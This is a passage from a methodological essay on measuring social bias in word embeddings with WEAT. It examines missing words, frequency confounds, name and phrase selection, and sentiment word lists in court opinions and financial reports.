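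The lists don't contain the hashtags and spellings such as "alwaaaaays" that Twitter users write, and each variant gets its own vector. Chaloner and Maldonado suggest that this splits a word's meaning across several vectors and dilutes its associations. All the listed words occur in the Twitter vectors, so a count of missing words would not reveal this problem.

In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) studied The Red Pill, a Reddit forum they place in a loose network of misogynist communities. The career and family test was significant there (p = 0.013), but the two tests involving the arts were not (p = 0.411 and 0.366). When they searched the forum's own vocabulary instead, the adjectives leaning most towards women included "casual" and "flirtatious", and those leaning most towards men included "visionary" and "tactician". None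 of these words is in the three standard tests.

Many of the listed words are missing from GAP because its vocabulary has only 7,400 words. The test of intelligence and appearance lost 39 of its 50 quality words, leaving four for intelligence and seven for appearance. The maths list shrank from eight words to two. A reader who sees only the row label would think the GAP score measures the same thing as the others.

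The missing words also cast doubt on a p-value. Here p is the share of possible splits that score higher than the real one. Eleven words can be split into groups of four and seven in only 330 ways, so p can't exceed 329/330, or about 0.997, yet the published figure is 0.9988. The program must have handled the missing words or the unequal lists in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. It may have reshuffled the words into equal halves. In that case, because the test statistic subtracts sums rather than averages, a list that had lost more words than the other would look different even if their average associations were the same.

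Anyone reporting a WEAT score should state how many words from each list were in the model's vocabulary. This count won't reveal changes in meaning. PubMed lacks only one of the listed words, so its count would be nearly complete even if many of the words had different meanings there.

### Ranking corpora by one test

A ranking of corpora is valid only if the word lists work equally well in all of them. That is doubtful for PubMed, even where the direction is as expected. The strength list contains "power", "potent" and "dominant", which biomedical authors use for statistical tests, drugs and genes, so PubMed's 0.48 and Google News's 0.89 may not measure the same association.

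The ranking also depends on how the analyst summarises the five tests. The next table shows the ranking recalculated from the published figures. The two-sided counts are based on doubling the smaller tail probability, and the last column averages absolute values.

| Corpus | Significant, one-sided | Significant, two-sided | Average d | Average size of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 5 | 5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
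| GAP | 2 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Twitter | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| PubMed, window 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.43 | 0.69 |
| PubMed, window 30 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

Google News ranks first on every measure, which supports that part of the conclusion. The results don't support ranking PubMed last, because when we count reversed associations, PubMed has more significant results than Twitter and an average effect of about the same size. GAP's second place means little because so many words are missing.

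Later papers have nevertheless repeated the original ranking. Stańczak and Augenstein report that the biomedical vectors had the lowest bias and the news vectors the highest, without mentioning the negative scores. Rios and colleagues cite the same results as agreeing with their own finding that strength and weakness is the most biased stereotype in biomedical literature, although the score for maths and arts is far larger in the opposite direction. In Rios and colleagues' own data, the career and family score was above 1.5 for papers from the 1990s but showed little bias for the 2010s, so PubMed's place in a ranking also depends on which decades the vectors cover.

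A difference in significance also does not show that two corpora differ. On maths and arts, Google News scores 1.02 and GAP 1.04, yet only the Google News score is significant. To show that two scores differ, the difference itself must be tested. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) provides a test that also allows for uncertainty in the vectors of rare words, which the permutation test does not account for. In one example, the effect sizes of two gender tests did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

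Some comparison of effect sizes may still be possible. *Semantic Properties* finds that a large gap between them usually reflects a real difference in bias. But in one of its experiments, the job titles that separated more cleanly into male and female had the lower effect size.

### Finding categories in the corpus itself

Chaloner and Maldonado dealt with missing and unsuitable words by drawing the test words from each corpus. They clustered each corpus's vocabulary into groups of words with similar vectors, 100 for GAP and 3,000 for each of the other corpora. From each cluster they took the words that leaned most towards the male terms and those that leaned most towards the female terms. One Google News cluster about food has "juicy_steaks" on the male side and "cakes_cupcakes" on the female side.

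This is a good way to find candidates because it works on hashtags and jargon and can turn up categories nobody thought to test. It also produces many harmless candidates, as its authors acknowledge. For example, a PubMed cluster puts "spermatocystitis" on one side and "endosalpingitis" on the other, which reflects anatomy.

The validation is weak because it ran WEAT on the selected words with the same male and female terms that were used to select them. Every cluster was significant, with p below 0.001, and the average d was 1.89 for Google News and 1.67 for GAP. But the lists were chosen so that every word on a cluster's male list has a higher association than every word on its female list. No reshuffling can produce a larger difference, so p would also be 0 for a cluster of random words if its lists were chosen the same way.

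The large effect sizes are equally uninformative. Google News has about 1,000 words per cluster, and the published examples list 20 words on each side. If the associations in a cluster were noise following a bell curve, the top 20 and bottom 20 words would give a d of about 1.98, or about 1.85 for GAP, which has 74 words per cluster. Chance alone would therefore produce effects at least as large as the reported averages.

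Statisticians call this double dipping, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines as naively using the same data to select a question and to answer it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that reusing data doesn't always invalidate a test. That depends on whether the selection rule affects the test statistic. Here it does, because both measure the same gender association. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help. Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, apply such a correction, but they too select words with the gender lists they then use in WEAT.

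Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) had already published a better method in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* They also cluster the vocabulary and pick the words closest to each group of names. To judge significance, they rotate all the word vectors together at random while leaving the names in place, which preserves the words' relations to one another but breaks any link with the names. They then select the closest words again. They do this 10,000 times, with a new rotation each time, and count how often the newly selected words score as high as the original ones. Because the words are reselected after every rotation, chance in the selection can raise the scores on both sides of the comparison. Unlike a test that every cluster passes, this one can come out negative. On vectors that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias, they found far fewer significant associations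 for the most gendered groups of names.

A simpler safeguard is to split the documents in half, find the categories in vectors trained on one half, and test them in vectors trained separately on the other. A category that only reflects noise in the first half should fail in the second.

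## Preparing the text: phrases, names and words with several senses

Before training begins, someone has to decide what counts as a word. Training programs usually treat every string of letters between two spaces as one word and give it one vector. This splits the single term "pro hac vice" into three words, and it gives "Washington" only one vector, although in a court opinion the name can mean a litigant, a president, a state or a city. Both problems carry over into any test that uses the vectors.

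### Joining phrases

"Pro hac vice" means "for this time only", and courts use it when they admit an outside lawyer to a single case. Adding the vectors for "pro", "hac" and "vice" does not give that meaning, partly because "vice" also occurs in "vice president" and in gambling prosecutions. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, made the same point with "Air Canada", whose meaning doesn't follow from "air" and "Canada", and proposed a simple method for finding such phrases automatically. The web vectors behind the original WEAT results included no phrases. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early version of the WEAT paper, call this an important limitation. For their occupation test, they had to shorten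 "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and drop job titles they couldn't shorten this way.

Matthews and colleagues chose which phrases to join by scoring neighbouring words with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ] / −ln p(a, b)

Here p(a) and p(b) are the words' shares of all the words in the corpus, and p(a, b) is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the same total. The numerator is the pointwise mutual information, which is zero when the words occur together as often as expected by chance. The denominator is the highest value the numerator could reach for a pair of that frequency, so the score runs from −1 to 1. Matthews and colleagues required a score of at least 0.5 and ran the procedure twice.

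Three cases with invented frequencies show what the rule does.

| Pair | p(a) | p(b) | p(a, b) | Frequency relative to chance | NPMI | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pro hac | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000008 | 80,000 times | 0.96 | Yes |
| the court | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 5 times | 0.28 | No |
| with prejudice | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 42 times | 0.38 | No |

The first pass joins "pro hac" into one unit, and the second can then add "vice" to it. The rule also correctly leaves "the court" as two words, since the pair is frequent mainly because each word is common. But it fails to join "with prejudice", a legal idiom that has nothing to do with bigotry. When a court dismisses a case with prejudice, the claimant can't bring it again.

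Rearranging the formula shows why. A pair reaches 0.5 only if

p(a, b) ≥ (p(a) × p(b))^(2/3)

For "with prejudice" the right-hand side is 0.000113, so 56% of all uses of "prejudice" would have to follow "with". In the example only 25% do. "Without prejudice", which describes a dismissal that leaves the claimant free to try again, needs a smaller share because "without" is rarer. If "without" makes up 0.001 of the corpus, 17% of the uses of "prejudice" are enough. The program could therefore give "without prejudice" its own vector and still treat "with prejudice" as two separate words. The vector for "prejudice" would then lean towards the harsher type of dismissal only because "with" is more common than "without".

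The rule is very lenient for rare words. Two words as rare as "pro" and "hac" in the table need to occur together in only about 2% of their uses. An uncommon first name and surname can easily meet this threshold if they belong to a judge or a frequent litigant. The program then treats the full name as one unit, so its occurrences no longer contribute to the separate vectors for the first name and surname.

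Software settings also affect which phrases are found. The phrase finder that Rehurek (2011) wrote for Gensim, a Python library for training embeddings, offers both NPMI and a score based on Mikolov and colleagues' method. The Mikolov score is multiplied by the size of the vocabulary, so the same threshold can be strict in one corpus and lax in another. The program also has an optional list of connecting words, including "of", "and", "with" and "without", which can appear inside a phrase but not at either end. This option lets the program find "State of Washington" in one pass, but prevents it from joining "with prejudice" at any threshold.

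Matthews and colleagues don't name their program. Their published word lists include "board-of-directors", "hiring-and-firing" and "mom-and-dad", and no phrase in them starts or ends with a connecting word, which suggests they used a similar option. The lists also contain fragments such as "Senior-Vice" and "Chief-Financial", which are missing "President" and "Officer". An analyst can find errors like these by reading the most frequent joined phrases, and can add missed idioms by hand from a legal dictionary. Models that give a word a different vector in each sentence mostly avoid the problem.

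### Which words stand for people

The original WEAT lists represent people by their given names, which court opinions seldom use. Matthews and colleagues illustrate this with a passage from *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a case about a child welfare worker who lost his job after joining a gay softball league. The passage refers to him once as "Gerald Bostock", twice as "Mr. Bostock" and twice by a pronoun. A test on given names would use only one of these five mentions and miss the sentences about disparaging comments and his dismissal.

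Using surnames captures more of the text. The 2010 US census file covers surnames with at least 100 bearers and gives the percentage of bearers in each racial group. Matthews and colleagues accepted only surnames with more than 90% of their bearers in one group, which kept misclassification low but made the lists less typical of the groups. Many African Americans have surnames that are also common among White Americans, and the rule excludes these. Roughly a quarter of the 164 names on the African American list are West African, such as Okafor, Mensah and Diallo, and many of the others are rare. Results for these names may not hold for Black litigants called Williams or Johnson.

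A lower threshold would include more typical names but mix the groups. An analyst could avoid a threshold by calculating the association s for every surname and checking whether it rises or falls with the census percentage. Caliskan and colleagues used a similar method when they compared occupation words with the share of women in each occupation.

Surnames don't indicate gender, so the court study used pronouns and nouns such as "man" and "girls". Pronouns cover many of the mentions that given names miss, but they don't always refer to a particular man or woman. Older legal prose uses "he" for any person, as in "a defendant who fails to object waives his right", so the vector for "he" partly represents litigants in general. "Boys" and "girls" refer to children rather than adults, and many of the children in court opinions will appear in custody and abuse cases.

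For the lists of judges' names, Matthews and colleagues kept first names that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time. These names suit the corpus, but the test can also pick up associations with the office of judge, a problem discussed at the end of this section.

### Names that are also other words

"Virginia" is a woman's name and a state, "May" is a name, a month and a verb, and many companies use their founders' surnames. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues explain that an embedding combines all uses of a word into a single vector. If most uses of "Virginia" refer to the state, its score in a gender test will mostly reflect the state's litigation. Matthews and colleagues used three filters to address this problem, but each can let ordinary words through or remove real names.

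The simplest method was to look up only the capitalised form of each name. This separates the surname "Won" from the verb, except where the verb is capitalised in a heading or at the start of a sentence, but it does not separate a person called Washington from the state. Automatic capitalisation also misspells some names, turning "McIntire" into "Mcintire". That spelling appears in the surname groups of Swinger and colleagues, and its vector reflects only the uses of the name that were typed that way.

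Phrase joining removes some places and companies. Once the program treats "State of Washington" and "Commonwealth of Virginia" as single units, they no longer affect the vectors for "Washington" and "Virginia". Joining "Goldman Sachs" matters for the same reason, because "Sachs" is on the European list. But "Washington law" and "a Virginia court" may remain unjoined. Suppose "State" makes up 0.002 of the corpus and "Washington" 0.0001. By the rule above, "State of Washington" must then account for 34% of all uses of "Washington" before the program joins it. The same rule also removes full names when the program joins them. This affects tests on given names most, since a person's first name may appear only as part of the full name.

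For the last filter, the analyst averages the vectors of all the names to get a central point (the centroid), calculates each name's cosine with it, and discards the 20% of names with the lowest values. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues devised this filter for a test of names that both men and women have, and gave "Will" as an example of a problem name. They didn't apply it to the lists they had borrowed from psychologists, so the standard test of careers and families still has "Bill" among its eight male names, although a capitalised "Bill" in a court opinion is often a piece of legislation.

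The 20% figure is arbitrary. If only 5% of the names have another common use, at least three quarters of the discarded names were harmless. If 30% do, the filter misses at least a third of the ambiguous ones. The filter can also remove a minority's names because they differ from the majority's. For example, if 80 names have the vector (1, 0) and 20 names from a smaller group have the vector (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.92, 0.16). The larger group's names have a cosine of 0.99 with that average and the smaller group's have 0.73, so the filter discards the whole smaller group, although none of its names is ambiguous. Real groups overlap more, but Matthews and colleagues used one average for all the census surnames. A separate average for each group would avoid the problem.

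Swinger and colleagues replaced the average with a classifier, a program trained to distinguish names from an equal number of other frequent words. They then dropped the 20% of names that the classifier scored as least name-like. The removed names tended to occur in text far more often than their number of bearers would suggest. An analyst can therefore check for such names directly by comparing each surname's rank in the census with its rank in the corpus, then reading sample sentences for the names whose ranks differ widely. Some of these will be the names of famous people, which the analyst may want to keep.

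The lists that Matthews and colleagues published still contain many names with other meanings, despite all three filters. The African American surnames include "Killings", "Smokes" and "Outing", the European ones "Crisco" and "Hickory", the Asian and Pacific Islander ones "Won" and "Song", and the Native American ones "Cowboy" and "Laughing". All of these are real surnames, but their vectors will partly reflect the ordinary words. Some of the judges' names have other uses specific to law. "Terry" is also the name of a type of police stop, "Alice" is the short name of a leading patent case, "Mark" can mean a trademark, and "Sue" appears in the "Right to Sue" letters issued by a US agency that handles discrimination complaints.

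A single word with a second meaning distorts the score more when the list is short. If that meaning shifts one name's association by three standard deviations, the average for a list of n names shifts by 3/n standard deviations, and d changes by about the same amount. The change is 0.02 for the 164 African American surnames, 0.04 for the 76 judges' names and 0.38 for the eight male names that include "Bill". The last figure is nearly twice the size of either score for tone that those eight names produced in the court study. "Killings" therefore can't explain the surname results, but "Bill" could have determined the sign of a score from the short list.

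### Rare names and common names

Longer lists don't help when all the names in a group share a fault, and the most likely one is rarity. Embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, whatever the words mean. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) measured the gender lean of the vocabulary of English Wikipedia. In GloVe vectors, more common words leaned less towards the female terms. In vectors from skip-gram, the version of word2vec that Matthews and colleagues used, the most common words leaned male on average, with medium to large effects. A measure based directly on pointwise mutual information, without vectors, showed no strong average lean at any frequency, although it was noisy for rare words.

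That comparison doesn't rule out that common words really are more male, through indirect associations that only the vectors capture. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested this by randomly shuffling all the words of Wikipedia before training, which destroys every real association and leaves only the frequencies. The similarity between two words still depended on how common they were, with GloVe, skip-gram and a third algorithm, FastText. The effect persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

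Valentini and colleagues then changed the frequency of a single group word, "he". In Wikipedia, "he" occurs about 12 million times and "she" about 3.5 million. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until only 10,000 uses were left, which made the word rare without changing the kind of sentence it appears in. In GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" then leaned towards "she" more strongly than "hostess" did. They found the same effect when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

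With skip-gram, the change mainly affected common words, which moved towards "he" when "he" was more frequent. "Granted" and "denied" are common words in court opinions, so this distortion could affect the test on motions. It should largely cancel out if the words in the two outcome lists are equally common, but Matthews and colleagues don't report how common they are.

*Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* shows how word frequency can affect a test on names. An earlier version, *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), gives the figures for 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. An area's WEAT score against Black names had a correlation of 0.23 with its residents' average IAT score. After the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to White ones,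 the coefficient fell to 0.06. Three of the other four correlations had the wrong sign even before this control. For example, areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores against Black names.

Name frequency accounts for nearly all of the link with the IAT but less of the link with residential segregation, where the coefficient shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12. The segregation coefficient was also −0.12, and still statistically significant, with the standard controls for income, education and population.

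In the court study, the comparison using Native American surnames is most at risk. Matthews and colleagues found only 46 of these surnames, even after lowering the minimum from 300 opinions to 30. They cut the European list to 46 names to match, but kept its minimum at 300. The Native American names were therefore probably much rarer in the opinions, which alone could make them look worse. The vector for a name found in only 30 opinions may also reflect a few disputes involving one family. Even without these problems, shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.21 with 46 names a side, twice that with the longest lists. Many of the names, such as Begaye, Tsosie and Yazzie, are Navajo, so the list doesn't represent Native Americans as a whole.

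Equal numbers of names don't solve the problem in everyday text either. When some African American names were too rare for the web vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues deleted them and removed the same number of European American names at random. This made the lists equal in length but didn't match the names by frequency. The gender terms in the court study have a similar mismatch. The male list has "he", "him" and "his" and the female list has "she", "her" and "hers", so the counterpart of "his", one of the most common words in English, is the rare "hers".

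Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing group words with similar average frequencies. For the Native American comparison, this would mean pairing each of the 46 names with a European surname that occurs in about as many opinions. Where the lists can't be matched, they suggest duplicating random documents with the rarer words in them before training, but warn that balancing many words at once is hard. Van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring name frequency and controlling for it in the analysis.

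An analyst can also use the shuffling experiment to check a particular test, by shuffling the corpus, retraining the vectors and rerunning the test with the same lists. Any consistent gap between the groups must then come from frequency. The gap in average cosine is a better guide here than d, which can be large even when the gap is tiny.

### Judges' names and the judge's office

The names in a list can have more in common than their frequency. Many of the first names in judicial opinions belong to judges, most of them men, so men's names may lie near "granted" because men made the rulings.

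Comparing male judges' names with female judges' names doesn't cancel this out. If a corpus gives the first names of 100 judges (88 men and 12 women) and 200 parties (half of them women), judges make up 47% of the men named (88 of 188) but only 11% of the women (12 of 112). The vectors for men's names will therefore reflect far more of the language that surrounds judges, including the verbs for granting and affirming.

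Pronouns offer a partial check, because judges refer to themselves as "I" or "we" and use "he" and "she" mainly for parties and witnesses. The gender terms also gave a positive score on motions, but it was small enough to be noise. A more direct check would be to delete the judges' names from the text and retrain the vectors. The names can be found from the lines at the top and bottom of each opinion and from titles such as "Judge" and "Justice". If men's names were still closer to "granted", their use as judges' names could not be the reason.

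## Choosing words for good and bad outcomes

Unsuitable quality words can spoil a bias test as easily as unsuitable names, and they are harder to spot. An analyst may see at once that "Killings" is an awkward surname but miss that "assault" no longer expresses disapproval in a specialised vocabulary.

### Words that name the subject of a case

In a court opinion, words such as "assault", "divorce" and "prison" usually name the subject of the case, and judges need them whether they rule for a prisoner or against one.

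An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose a test has two unpleasant words. One group's names have an average cosine of 0.10 with the pleasant words and 0.05 with each unpleasant word, so the group's association is +0.05. Another group's association is +0.02, so the first group appears to be favoured. Now suppose one of the unpleasant words is "assault", and the first group's names appear so often in criminal cases that their cosine with it is 0.25, although no judge has written harshly about anyone in the group. The average for the unpleasant words rises to 0.15, the first group's association falls to −0.05, and the order of the groups reverses.

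In a longer list each word matters less. If one word out of 25 rises by 0.20, the association falls by only 0.008 and the order stays the same. Four such words lower it by 0.032, which is enough to reverse the order. The standard list of 25 unpleasant words has more than four candidates for such a rise. It includes "abuse", "accident", "death", "kill" and "murder" as well as "assault", "divorce", "jail" and "prison". The pleasant list also has a few words with legal uses. "Gift" is a subject of tax and inheritance cases, "honor" is part of "Your Honor", and "vacation" can mean setting aside a judgment.

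The distortion cancels out if both groups appear equally often in the same kinds of case. If they don't, the test has detected a real difference, which someone studying policing or prosecution may want to measure. A list of only crime words would measure it more clearly. An analyst who mixes crime words with "ugly" and "rotten" can't tell whether a low score comes from the cases or from the judges' attitudes.

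### General descriptors in Swiss judgments

Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca, in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, used a general word list to look for loaded descriptions of people in the factual part of judgments, and then checked whether a model trained to predict the outcomes had learned from them. They took their words from HolisticBias, a collection of English terms for describing people. Smith, Hall and colleagues, in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), had assembled it with help from experts and people with lived experience of the terms. The version that Wehnert and colleagues used has 769 terms, 70 of which experts had labelled "dispreferred", meaning roughly that the people described would rather others didn't use them. The first version had only 48 such terms, and Smith, Hall and colleagues invite readers to contribute more, so the result of a test can depend on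 the version.

Wehnert and colleagues translated the 70 terms into German, French and Italian by machine, added synonyms, plurals and gendered forms, and searched 59,709 cases for them. The court had dismissed 76.2% of these cases. For each word, they tested whether the percentage of its uses that occurred in dismissed cases differed from 76.2%.

| Word | Usual meaning in a judgment | Uses | Share in dismissed cases |
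|---|---|---|---|
| victime (French) | victim | 3,928 | 79.7% |
| Opfer (German) | victim | 672 | 79.6% |
| berechtigt (German) | having a right to something | 712 | 79.8% |
| intitulé (French) | titled | 709 | 83.6% |
| en danger (French) | in danger | 695 | 69.2% |
| Hausfrau (German) | housewife | 144 | 56.3% |

"Entitled" is on the list because in English it can describe someone who expects special treatment. Translating it as "berechtigt" and "intitulé" removed this insulting sense before the search began. "Berechtigt" describes a person who has a right, for instance to a pension, and "intitulé" mostly introduces the title of a document.

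The test also flagged "JAP", which leaned towards successful appeals. The word is a slur in English, but in French-speaking Switzerland it stands for *juge d'application des peines*, a judge who supervises the serving of sentences. In the canton of Vaud, this judge decides on conditional release, according to Infoprisons' guide *Rappel des procédures* (2013), and an official report by the canton uses the same abbreviation. Wehnert and colleagues don't discuss the word, but in a Swiss court record it is far more likely to mean the judge.

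The words for "victim" have their usual meaning, but they don't describe a social group. Wehnert and colleagues print two passages that use them. In the French one, a lower court had found that an employee was not the victim of bullying at work. In the German one, a man ordered to leave Switzerland complained that he had fallen victim to an agent provocateur of the US drug agency. Both appeals succeeded, but the model predicted that both would fail, and the word for "victim" pushed it towards that prediction.

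Wehnert and colleagues conclude that they found language artefacts rather than social bias. An artefact here is a word that happens to go with one outcome, so a model can use it as a shortcut. Their list of flagged words supports this conclusion. The German "Hausfrau" (housewife) leaned towards success, but its Italian equivalent "casalinga" leaned towards dismissal. The French "non protégé" (unprotected) leaned towards success in the masculine and dismissal in the feminine. A prejudice against housewives or unprotected people would be unlikely to change direction with the language or the grammatical gender.

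Some words may have been flagged only because of how the test was done. It counted every occurrence, so a single judgment that used a word ten times counted ten times. It also compared every word with the same dismissal rate, although the rate may vary between languages and areas of law. For example, several words for disabled people were associated with success, perhaps because they occur in disputes over disability benefits. The threshold for significance was a lenient 0.1. With p-values of 0.021 and 0.014, "Opfer" and "berechtigt" would not remain significant after a correction for the 47 words flagged, let alone for all the words tested. "Victime" would, since its p-value is below one in ten million.

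An artefact can still do harm. If a model treats "victim" as a sign of a weak case, it may underestimate the chances of actual victims. But the remedy is to correct how the model uses that word. A developer who interpreted the flag as prejudice against a group would look for the wrong cause.

### Negative words in company reports

Researchers in finance met the same problem earlier, when they rated the tone of company reports by counting the negative words in the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a list drawn up for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) checked that list against 50,115 annual reports by US companies from 1994 to 2008. They found that 73.8% of the negative word count came from words that are not usually negative in finance. These included "tax", "costs", "capital" and "liability", which are ordinary items in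 a company's accounts, and "vice", which appears mostly in "vice president".

The 73.8% figure is a share of occurrences, not of distinct words, and a few very common words account for much of it. Seven words make up more than a quarter of the count, and only one of them, "loss", is really negative. WEAT averages over the words on a list, so a common word has no more influence than a rare one, and the figure does not mean that 73.8% of a WEAT list would be unsuitable. Loughran and McDonald found that the Harvard list and their own gave similar results once they reduced the weight of common words.

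"When Is a Liability Not a Liability?" distinguishes two problems with words that a general-purpose list wrongly counts as negative in company reports. Words like "tax" occur in nearly every report and add noise, which hides a real relationship between tone and share prices. Words like "mine" and "cancer" can create a false relationship because they identify an industry. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, "mine" made up more than a quarter of the supposedly negative words. Similarly, "assault" identifies criminal cases in court opinions.

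To build a better list, Loughran and McDonald went through every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports and judged its most likely use. Their list had 2,337 negative words, of which 1,121 were also on the Harvard list. The additions include "restated", because a company that restates its accounts has usually found a mistake in them. They then compared each report's proportion of negative words with the company's share price over the four days from its publication. Reports that were more negative by the new list went with lower returns, while the Harvard list showed no pattern. The correlation for the new list was only −0.021, against −0.004 for the Harvard list, so tone measured with either list explained very little of the price movement.

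A word list adapted to one field may be useless in another. "Litigation", "plaintiffs" and "felony" are negative in a company report but neutral in a court opinion, just as "tax" is neutral in a set of accounts.

Word lists also become outdated. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that Loughran and McDonald's negative words have become less negative in annual reports over time. One possible reason is that companies know the list. According to Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, some companies replace listed words with synonyms that are not on the list. Loughran and McDonald foresaw this and made the list long so that it would be hard to avoid. The list is still being revised, and the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year each discarded word was removed.

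### Growing a list from seeds

Experts take a long time to go through thousands of words by hand. Rice and Zorn automated most of this work with a method that needs only a few seed words, chosen for their clear tone. The method adds the vectors of the positive seeds and subtracts those of the negative seeds. The words nearest to the result become the positive dictionary, weighted so that some count more than others. Reversing the subtraction gives the negative dictionary.

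The subtraction matters because words with opposite meanings occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. In a toy example, the first number in each vector represents tone and the second represents how typical the word is of legal writing. The positive seed is "persuasive" at (0.8, 0.6) and the negative seed is "frivolous" at (−0.8, 0.6).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "persuasive" | Cosine after subtracting "frivolous" |
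|---|---|---|---|
| courteous | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| plaintiff | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| baseless | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.6 |

"Plaintiff" looks fairly positive if judged only by its closeness to "persuasive", because both are legal words. Subtracting "frivolous" from "persuasive" leaves (1.6, 0), which has no legal component, so "plaintiff" becomes neutral. Real vectors don't cancel as neatly. If the positive seeds describe people and the negative ones describe arguments, that difference remains after the subtraction and affects the whole list. So does any association the seeds have with a particular group.

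Rice and Zorn tested the method on a large benchmark dataset from computational linguistics, where it estimated the sentiment of the texts more accurately than well-known general dictionaries did. This is good evidence because the benchmark has known answers to check the estimates against.

The evidence from courts is weaker. Rice and Zorn also applied the method to US federal appellate decisions, but judges don't rate the tone of their own opinions, so there are no ratings to check the results against. Researchers could ask lawyers to rate the tone of a sample of opinions without seeing the dictionary scores, and then check which dictionary's scores best matched the lawyers' ratings.

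If judges have changed the words they use for praise and criticism, a dictionary built from one era may not suit another. In a study such as Jinturkar's, which applied the same everyday words to opinions from 1860 to 2009, that change in language could look like a change in bias. An analyst could check for this by building a separate dictionary from each era and counting the words they share. However, a low overlap might also come from the method, because each era has less text than the whole corpus, so its vectors are noisier and the nearest words depend more on chance. Two dictionaries built from random halves of a single era would provide a baseline. If they overlapped as little as the dictionaries from different eras, the differences between eras would not be evidence of a change in language.

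WEAT's standard formula gives every word in an expanded list equal weight, so the words' original weights are lost and a doubtful word at the end of a long list counts as much as the best one. A weighted average or a shorter list would avoid this.

### Judging words in context

Experts can make mistakes that an algorithm avoids. In *Automatic Domain Adaptation Outperforms Manual Domain Adaptation for Predicting Financial Outcomes* (2019), Sedinkina, Breitkopf and Schütze adapted the Harvard list to finance automatically and compared the result with Loughran and McDonald's list. They trained word2vec vectors on 60,432 annual reports, then trained a classifier to use those vectors to tell the Harvard dictionary's negative words from its other words. They relabelled each word using a version of the classifier that had not seen its original label, so a word such as "tax" lost its negative label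 if companies used it differently from most negative words. This cut the list from 4,188 negative words to 338.

The short automatic list predicted share prices better than Loughran and McDonald's. When the proportion of negative words in a report was one standard deviation higher, the company's return over the next few days was 0.23 percentage points lower if the words were counted with the automatic list, and 0.08 points lower with Loughran and McDonald's. For volatility, the size of later price swings, the effect was more than three times as large with the automatic list.

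Some differences between the lists reflect mistakes in human judgement. Most people would mark "god" as positive, but in annual reports it usually appears in the phrase "act of God", and its nearest neighbours are "terrorism" and "war". "Compromise" is close to "negotiated settlement" in everyday text, but its neighbours in the reports include "breaches" and "jeopardize". Sedinkina and colleagues conclude that annotators make mistakes when they judge words from memory rather than from their use in the corpus.

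That conclusion is better supported than the paper's title. A list can predict share prices well without being an accurate list of negative words, and even the better model explained only about 1% of the variation in returns. Sedinkina and colleagues also didn't test annotators who could see the words in context, though they recommend showing the context when a list has to be made by hand. Automatic methods don't always do better, either. In the same comparison, a financial list that William Hamilton and colleagues had grown from a handful of seed words had no significant effect on returns, and its effect on volatility went in the wrong direction. The successful method used far more human input, starting from thousands of words that people had already labelled.

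Because the word lists in a bias test are short, an analyst can combine an algorithm with human judgement. The algorithm generates candidate words, a program prints about 20 random sentences containing each one, and two people who know the field independently decide whether the word expresses approval, disapproval or neither. "Compromise" would probably fail this check in court opinions, where it often just means a settlement.

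### Words for winning and losing

An analyst can avoid judgements of tone by using words that name outcomes. Matthews and colleagues used "granted" and "affirmed" for success and "denied" and "overruled" for failure. These words have more definite meanings than "courteous" or "baseless".

The same legal outcome is good for one party and bad for the other. "Affirmed" means that a higher court has left a decision in place, so the person who appealed has lost. Suppose convicted defendants from one group file 100 appeals and the court affirms 90 of the convictions, while for another group it affirms 60 out of 100. The first group's names will appear near "affirmed" more often, and a test that treats "affirmed" as a good word will count this in the group's favour, although its members lost more often. "Overruled" is also ambiguous, because judges overrule objections and old precedents as well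 as motions. "Denied" can refer to something the defendant did, as in "he denied the charge".

Negation also causes problems. Loughran and McDonald noticed that companies often report bad news with a negated positive word, as in "did not benefit", and ignored positive words that closely followed "not" or "never". Embeddings are trained without this exception, so "the motion was not granted" moves a name closer to "granted". The safest outcome list is therefore narrow, with phrases such as "motion granted" joined into single units and the party who made the motion marked separately from the party who opposed it.

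Researchers can also use outcomes to choose the words. For *The colour of finance words*, García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) collected transcripts of 85,530 earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with analysts. They used an algorithm to find words and two-word phrases that went with rises or falls in the share price. It picked "momentum" as very positive and "issues" as very negative, neither of which is on Loughran and McDonald's lists. Because it included phrases, it could treat "best quarter" differently from "best estimate".

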